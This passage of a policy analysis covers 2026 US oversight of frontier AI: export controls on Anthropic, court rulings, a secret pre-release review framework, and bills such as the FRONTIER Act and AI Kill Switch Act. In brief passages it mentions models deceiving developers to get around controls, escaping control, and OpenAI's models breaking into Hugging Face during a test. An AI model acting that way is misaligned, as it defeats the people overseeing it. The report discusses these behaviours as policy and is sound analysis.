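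A narrower claim, that the government punished Anthropic for its opinions, may be more promising. The First Amendment forbids such punishment, whatever power officials use. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over the same issue. After the export letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel the company, according to Rozenshtein. The government reportedly had no plan to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

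But Hegseth did not write the letter, and Lutnick did not mention Anthropic's views in it. Amazon's report gave officials a nonpolitical reason to act, and an administration official told Axios that no other model then passed the bar Mythos had set. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of its next model, which suggests that its concern extended beyond Anthropic. A judge would need better evidence of motive than is now public.

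### Due process

The government normally has to give its reasons and hear a response before it deprives someone of a protected interest. The letter Anthropic received contained no specifics and took effect immediately. According to the company source, officials had mentioned a "national security threat" by phone that afternoon but refused to elaborate.

The government can reply that courts let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. A widely available model with a breached safeguard might count as an emergency. Officials had also talked to Anthropic for hours that day, and the company could apply for a license. The Supreme Court has also said since the 1930s that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

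That last point is less convincing here because Anthropic lost its American customers as well. The government could say that the company chose to cut them off, but the government had left it no other practical way to comply. The talks also count for little if officials would not describe the threat, since Anthropic could then only obey or refuse. The government's strongest argument is its claim of urgency, but that justifies the first few days of the controls much better than the full eighteen. By the end of that period, the company had seen and retested the evidence.

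### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

No court has decided whether the directive was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

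Legion dropped the case in July after access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complained that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government may be able to avoid a ruling the same way next time. A letter takes effect in hours, and because a lawsuit takes months, officials can lift the control before a judge reaches the merits. The developer also has a strong reason not to sue, because the department it would sue decides on its license.

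### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Courts have ruled on another attempt to pressure Anthropic. The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024, and in the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That would have been a far bolder use of the Act than Biden's demand for reports.

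Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. Agencies obeyed quickly, including the NNSA, which had tested Claude for nuclear dangers. It told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

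Two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire case that Anthropic posed such a danger was in four pages by an under secretary, who warned of hidden access that would let the company disable Claude during a war. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the military had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that had been so hostile in the press.

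Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had gone beyond the statute. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security and that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she refused to defer to the officials' stated fear because their own conduct contradicted it. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, the under secretary who had written the four pages emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a contract.

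The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the designation under the other statute, took nearly the opposite approach. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the government, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Anthropic said it disagreed and might seek further review.

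The two judges were partly answering different questions. Lin asked why officials had acted and whether the risk they described was real. Katsas asked whether a reasonable secretary could worry about what Anthropic might build into a future model, and the company's lack of access to models it has already delivered does not resolve that concern. His approach strongly favors the government, because almost any supplier could in theory design its product to misbehave. Lin's approach has a weakness too, because a company that publicly objects to some military uses gives its customer an honest reason for caution, and it can be hard to tell that caution from punishment.

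Neither ruling applies straightforwardly to export controls. A government has more freedom in choosing its suppliers than in regulating what a company sells to everyone else, so Katsas's deference to the Pentagon as a buyer does not necessarily extend to Lutnick's letter. But judges have traditionally deferred to the government on exports too. Anthropic also won several of its claims before Lin under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export statute exempts export controls from most of that Act. Lin rejected the company's *ultra vires* claim, which is the kind that could still be brought against an export control.

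A developer that received another such letter would therefore have to rely mostly on the Constitution. It would also have some choice about where to sue. Katsas's opinion binds trial judges in Washington, where Legion sued, but not in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters and could file.

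## The unpublished review framework and its first use

Two weeks after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public, at the Trump administration's request. The agencies had not yet finished the benchmark or the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on June 2, so OpenAI and the administration worked out the review as they went along. Officials finished the framework around August 1, and the White House has refused to publish it.

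### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

OpenAI said in the week of Trump's order that it would take part in the voluntary reviews, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off its models on June 12.

The request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Neither office can order a company to hold back a product. But on June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary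 Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. The company accepted the limit because it considered this the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

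Axios's source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly supported that comparison. On ExploitBench, a hacking test CAISI also uses, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical" on the company's own scale.

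Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it chose them and told officials afterwards. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reports that customers needed government clearance.

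During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch that night and released the model to the public on July 9, after 13 days of limited access.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI had said that it received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). Both statements can be true, since OpenAI waited for permission that the law did not require.

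Altman also said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what they were. The changes may have fixed a serious weakness, which is what the review's supporters want it to do, or they may have been minor concessions that helped end the delay. CAISI's test results might show which, but they are not public.

OpenAI waited 13 days between the partners' access and the public release. Trump's order sets no limit on that period, so its 30-day cap on government access would not have shortened the wait, even if the framework had been in force.

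### A finished framework that only companies have seen

In July, ONCD reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies jointly sent back edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it.

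White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the companies had come to review the "current draft", so some of the wording may not have been final.

The administration planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The official who had confirmed the framework's completion did not claim that it was secret by law, but said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

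Trump's order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which sets out the review procedure. The government could probably publish most of the framework without revealing any test questions or the passing score.

One reported term of the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, meaning those with public weights (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The drawback is that a developer cannot take back weights once people have copied them, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening. If the exempt models are well behind the frontier, though, reviewing them would occupy scarce testers for little benefit. The definition of "lower-cost" therefore matters a good deal, but it is not public.

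### GPT-6 Astra and later models

The administration also reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Altman confirmed the review on September 2 and called it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He noted that it was voluntary but said OpenAI "of course did it."

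Altman did not say how long the review took. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, so a full 30-day review before that release would have had to begin by August 4, the day White House staff took companies through the framework. The review may have been shorter, or officials may have started before they had a finished procedure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had itself slowed the release to add safety tests, so it is hard to tell whether the government caused any delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the model describes the company's own safeguards at length but does not mention the review.

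OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying customers within days of the limited release, although Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6, which customers had waited almost two weeks for. The review may have gone more smoothly this time, as Altman had predicted in July. Officials may also have been more comfortable because OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

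Much less is publicly known about other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release, and Anthropic had promised in June to give the government more early access. Neither fact shows how long officials spent on a particular model or whether they asked for changes.

### The attempts to see the framework

Several senators asked about the framework over the summer, and in September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

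Protect Democracy tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to hand over records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent on August 7 to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. Protect Democracy made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched in July under Trump's order.

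ONCD replied that limited resources would keep it from answering within 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release of the records, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group told the court it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued the case was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks, so several more could pass through review before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

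OSTP soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing about the framework.

In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld every record it had found,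 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index ONCD supplied to describe those records.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation and privilege |
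| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberation and privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

This list is more informative than the 132 blacked-out pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the 28 messages (27 emails and one Commerce Department letter) identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government said it withheld the messages because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. Companies apparently sent in customer lists, and officials wrote back about which customers could have the model.

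The earliest message is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, which supports Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval. The latest came two weeks after Astra's first release, so the government evidently kept clearing partners after the GPT-5.6 preview ended. The single Commerce letter may be the one Lutnick sent on June 26 to let selected organizations use Mythos 5.

The index applies the label "covered model" to messages from late June, but officials were not due to set the threshold for that label until August 1. Either they had settled on a threshold more than a month early, or they treated models as covered before they had one.

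The government also identified the draft executive order as its record on legal authority. Officials wrote the draft three days after Trump called off the May signing, and it includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The search evidently turned up no separate legal opinion on the finished framework. Protect Democracy criticizes the administration for setting up the process without "legal authority of any kind", but the lack of authority would matter only if officials started giving orders.

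### How strong are the reasons for withholding it?

The national security exemption covers only information properly classified under an executive order, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Agencies can sometimes classify a record after someone requests it, and a few passages might refer to the secret threshold. But ONCD claimed it could not safely separate and release any part of the seven pages. White House staff went through the framework with several large companies four days after the date on the document. Unless everyone at that meeting had a security clearance, much of the text was probably unclassified at the time.

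The other reasons for withholding the framework also have weaknesses. The 2015 law protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government, and it is not obvious how it covers a procedure the government wrote. Courts generally don't let agencies use the privilege for internal deliberation to hide a policy they have adopted. The government could argue that the text was still a draft, as Forlini's report suggests, or rely on the separate privilege for presidential communications, which can protect finished documents.

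The case for withholding the partners' names is much better. Competitors would like to see a developer's customer list, and spies would like to know which companies hold a powerful hacking model. But these reasons don't justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners. Companies badly want early access, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". If the criteria were published, companies could decide whether to apply without learning who else had been accepted.

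Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by November 6. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the release of any part that no exemption covers.

### Has the government created a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the administration has created a licensing system. Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, accepts that no single step did this but argues that the steps did so together. In his view, the administration now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who gets early access, and when developers may release them.

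Conner begins with the export directive against Anthropic, which he treats as a threat to every other developer. This is probably the best-supported part of his argument, since Kessler described much the same effect in July testimony to Congress. But the directive cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had offered to take part a week earlier. It more plausibly explains why OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

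The evidence that the government controlled early access is also strong. Altman told his staff that officials were approving individual customers, and the government's own index lists messages about cleared partners that continue into September.

There is less evidence that officials control the timing of public releases. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days while it waited for a go-ahead, but that is a single case. The public record does not show that officials delayed Astra.

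The claim about standards is the weakest, because the secret threshold in Trump's order determines which models the government wants to review, not which are safe enough to release. The framework may also set a release standard, or officials may apply one informally, but the framework's text is secret and OpenAI has not explained what it changed.

#### Can companies refuse?

The White House's main reply is that developers are free to decline. No law or rule stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 on June 26 instead of delaying it. A legal analysis published by Mondaq also describes the framework as expressly voluntary, but warns that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

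In the best-documented refusal, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 and faced export controls hours later. Officials might react more mildly to a developer that turned down a routine review, since in Anthropic's case they had a report of a specific weakness in a model already on the market. A developer considering a refusal would still have to assume that it could face the same controls.

#### Does it matter that no model has been formally denied?

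Supporters can also point out that the government has not formally denied any model a release. GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks, about what Altman had hoped for in June, and Astra followed in September. A government that wanted to control the industry could have been much more obstructive.

But the lack of a formal denial proves little, because the government has no licensing power and so cannot issue one. Officials can get much the same result by asking for changes until they are satisfied. A developer that makes the changes and waits will never receive a refusal, and the public will not learn what would have happened if the developer had stopped cooperating.

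#### Does secrecy protect the tests?

Another reply is that the government has to keep the system secret to protect its hacking tests and the companies' trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold the benchmark, the threshold and the customer lists, but not all seven pages of the procedure, especially since the government has already shown them to the companies it applies to.

The secrecy also favors large developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had edited the draft. A startup training its first powerful model might not know whom to ask for a review or how long to allow for one. Altman said in July that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". A developer that has not seen the framework cannot judge whether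 it is understandable and fair.

#### What the record supports

GPT-5.6's release worked much like licensing. Officials cleared the early customers, tested the model while OpenAI made changes, and gave what the company took as permission to proceed. The term "de facto licensing" is accurate because the process worked this way without being legally binding, as the White House correctly points out.

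It is less certain that the administration has run a licensing system since August. Officials have evidently continued to clear trusted partners, and OpenAI treated the review of Astra as something it would naturally do. But a company can cooperate because it values the tests or wants good relations with the government, without believing that it needs approval. The strongest evidence against a licensing system would be a developer that declined a review, or released a model over officials' objections, and faced no retaliation. The framework's text would also help, especially if it explains what officials may ask for when they find a problem and how a developer can dispute their findings. An ordinary license applicant can usually read the rules and appeal a refusal, so if the reviews work as licenses, developers have less protection than they would under an openly mandatory system.

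## Bills and statutes that would replace, fund or limit the orders

The White House could build its review of AI models in private partly because Congress had passed no statute on the subject. A later statute can confirm, fund, replace or forbid an executive measure. The House Science Committee voted in June 2026 for a proposal to write CAISI into law, and Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would create a legal process for suspending dangerous models, which the Commerce Department lacked when it improvised by sending Anthropic an export-control letter. The bill would also bar the president from restricting models on the same grounds in any other way.

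### A charter and a budget for CAISI

The Science Committee's bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, would make CAISI a statutory body called the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A commerce secretary could then no longer close it with a memo, but statutory status would not by itself give the center a right to test anyone's model.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25 but put off a decision on funding, Roll Call reported. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the 2026 amount. Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

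An authorizing law sets up a program and suggests a budget, but only an appropriations law provides the money. Congress has so far funded CAISI without passing an authorizing law for it. Trump's classified benchmark also lacks an authorizing law, and it has no public budget.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23 with four cosponsors, two from each party. The bill would sort developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of any tiers below it.

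| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
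| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Biden's 2023 order, but the bill also counts later training. If a developer takes a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and adds 0.2 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model under the bill.

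The bill would let officials raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. That would protect small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it would also leave officials unable to respond if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with less computation, which was already a weakness of Biden's threshold.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help with a weapon that was not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

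### Frameworks, audits and assessments

A large developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results it would consider worrying, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

Two kinds of outside reviewer would then check the company's work. Each year an auditor would determine whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For very large developers, an independent verification organization would assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days.

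The bill would make outside scrutiny compulsory but leave the work to private verification organizations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license them. CAISI would have no formal role. The bill wouldn't give any government agency the right to test models itself, or make release depend on an official's approval.

Those organizations would depend on the developers that hire them, much as financial auditors depend on their clients. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and funding to limit this problem, and an organization could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would also protect licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of losing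 a license to keep them careful.

They would also apply an unusual standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A reviewer might be able to estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but would also have to judge the value of better medicine or cheaper software. A very useful model could carry a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. That is defensible as economics, but the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

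Most of the bill would take time to implement. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, the main regulations would be due by June 30 and the first frameworks by January 1, 2028. A very large developer would have to hire a verification organization within a year of the department first licensing one with room for new clients. Until then, the government would have to rely on the president's voluntary review.

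Violating the reporting or assessment rules could bring a penalty of $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company of this size.

### Emergency orders in place of export letters

The commerce secretary could use the bill's emergency power before those regulations were issued. If he found that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", he could suspend or restrict its training, release or internal use, either for everyone or only for certain users. He could also issue a provisional order and complete the written finding later. The dates below assume that he serves a provisional order on March 1, 2027, and that the developer takes all the time allowed to request a hearing.

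| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The order takes effect. |
| March 4 | Last day to send Congress a copy and the reasons. |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing. |
| April 10 | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing. |
| April 15 | The order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one. |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding. |

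A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. Anyone who willfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison.

Anthropic would have had more protection under this procedure in June 2026 than it had under export law. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order. He would also have had to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent. At a hearing, he would have carried the burden of proof. Anthropic's finding that weaker public models could spot the same software flaws would have been useful evidence, since help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available.

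But Anthropic would probably not have reached a judge any sooner. The June controls lasted only 18 days, and the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power, or the secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. A claim that officials had used a valid power to punish a critic would seem to fall outside that exception, so the company might have had to wait to make its strongest argument.

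#### What the president could no longer do

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", may limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. If Congress passed this clause, a president who ignored it would be acting against the will of Congress, where Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb".

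Officials could avoid the clause because it depends on the government's stated or provable reason for acting. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not describe a danger, and the regulation he cited concerns foreign military-intelligence users. Officials could send a similar letter next year and argue that they were worried about espionage. A court could reject that explanation if the evidence pointed to catastrophic risk, but proving the real reason would take time.

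The clause would also do little about informal requests. The White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, for example, had no legal force for a court to remove. OpenAI could perhaps have sued for a declaration that officials had acted unlawfully, but a company that wants good relations with the government is unlikely to do so. The bill gives this right to sue only to the developer, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which challenged the June directive, could not have used it.

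### Fitting the bill around the classified benchmark

The FRONTIER Act does not mention the NSA, the classified benchmark or the voluntary review in Trump's June order, so all three could continue. The bill and the order would cover overlapping groups of models. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations could pass the NSA's classified hacking threshold without being a frontier model under the bill. The bill would also cover much larger models whose hacking skills are too poor for the order's review.

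The two systems could also reach different conclusions about the same model. A verification organization would choose its own tests, subject to the under secretary's approval, and the bill does not give it security clearances or access to the NSA's benchmark results. It might therefore publish a reassuring report on a model that the NSA considered dangerous. The simplest remedy would be to let cleared staff at these organizations see the NSA's results.

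Secrecy would cause more trouble in an emergency. The commerce secretary could base an order on the NSA's findings and send Congress the details in a classified annex. But if the developer asked for a hearing, the bill would require the secretary to hand over "all information" he had relied on, with no stated exception for secrets. He might have to share the NSA's findings with cleared company staff, or base the order on unclassified tests he could show to anyone. CAISI would be well suited to run those tests, though the bill gives it no role.

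The bill fits the order's review well in one respect. Developers must publish a report when they release a model, but they may delay publication during a confidential release for security reasons if they send the report to the under secretary. A company could therefore give a model to trusted partners first, as the order envisages, without yet telling the public what the model can do.

### The June draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

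Obernolte and Trahan's bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft they released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's rules with state laws and also shows how much the sponsors had changed the draft by July.

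The June version gave CAISI a larger role. Developers would have reported serious incidents to it, and its director could have ordered extra audits. The later version gives these tasks to the new under secretary. It also shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls. But it limits the independent assessments to very large developers, while the June version covered large ones too.

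They also dropped protections for whistleblowers and some measures that had little to do with catastrophes, such as notice of layoffs caused by AI. Dropping the whistleblower protections matters more for safety, because an employee may know about a hidden risk long before an outside reviewer finds it.

The draft had also included a voluntary federal program for testing models. If Congress had enacted it, Trump's review would have had a statutory counterpart, and a later president would have found it harder to make testing mandatory by order. The FRONTIER Act leaves open whether a president could do that.

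The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits in emergencies such as a loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

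A company without a working switch could owe $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could owe $20 million, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered, which is a lot to leave to an agency whose staff and budget Trump has cut.

Congress could pass both bills, but it would first have to reconcile them, because each gives a different department the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would also deny effect to any other law authorizing such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to the Act's emergency section. Without that reference, a developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could readily argue that only Commerce can issue one.

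### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had been introduced in the House and sent to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had pushed for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident.

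The CAISI bill had gone further, but still had to pass the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

#### The defense authorization bill

Members of Congress often attach stalled proposals to the annual defense authorization bill because it passes nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the fiscal 2027 bill on December 8. The House published its own version that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

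The research and testing title of the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no section on testing frontier models before release. The title's only section with AI in the heading would set up a pilot program for tools that protect the data in AI systems. Its other testing provisions cover weapons and military equipment. A relevant provision could still appear elsewhere, since the bill also contains an intelligence authorization act and a division called "Other Matters".

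Senators had also tried to add an AI exemption from antitrust law to the defense bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output, so developers that jointly slowed down for safety might need such an exemption. An executive order could not provide it, because a president can tell the Justice Department not to sue, but private companies and states can also bring antitrust cases.

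### GOLD EAGLE and an expiring law

On July 14, twelve days after the deadline, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws, and said it was already taking reports from several industries. Trump could order officials to run a clearinghouse without a statute, but companies also needed some assurance that they would not be sued for sharing information.

Congress had provided that assurance in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Officials often call the law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Gary Peters accused a colleague of confusing the two.

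The act's protections expired on September 30, 2025, and about six weeks passed before Congress revived them through short extensions in government funding laws. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the latest expiry date is December 11, 2026. The Defense Production Act is due to expire the same day. On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap bill that would extend the 2015 act again and fund the government through March 19, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

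Few members of Congress object to the act itself. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035, the draft Great American AI Act would have done much the same, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a long renewal. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to include a long renewal in the defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

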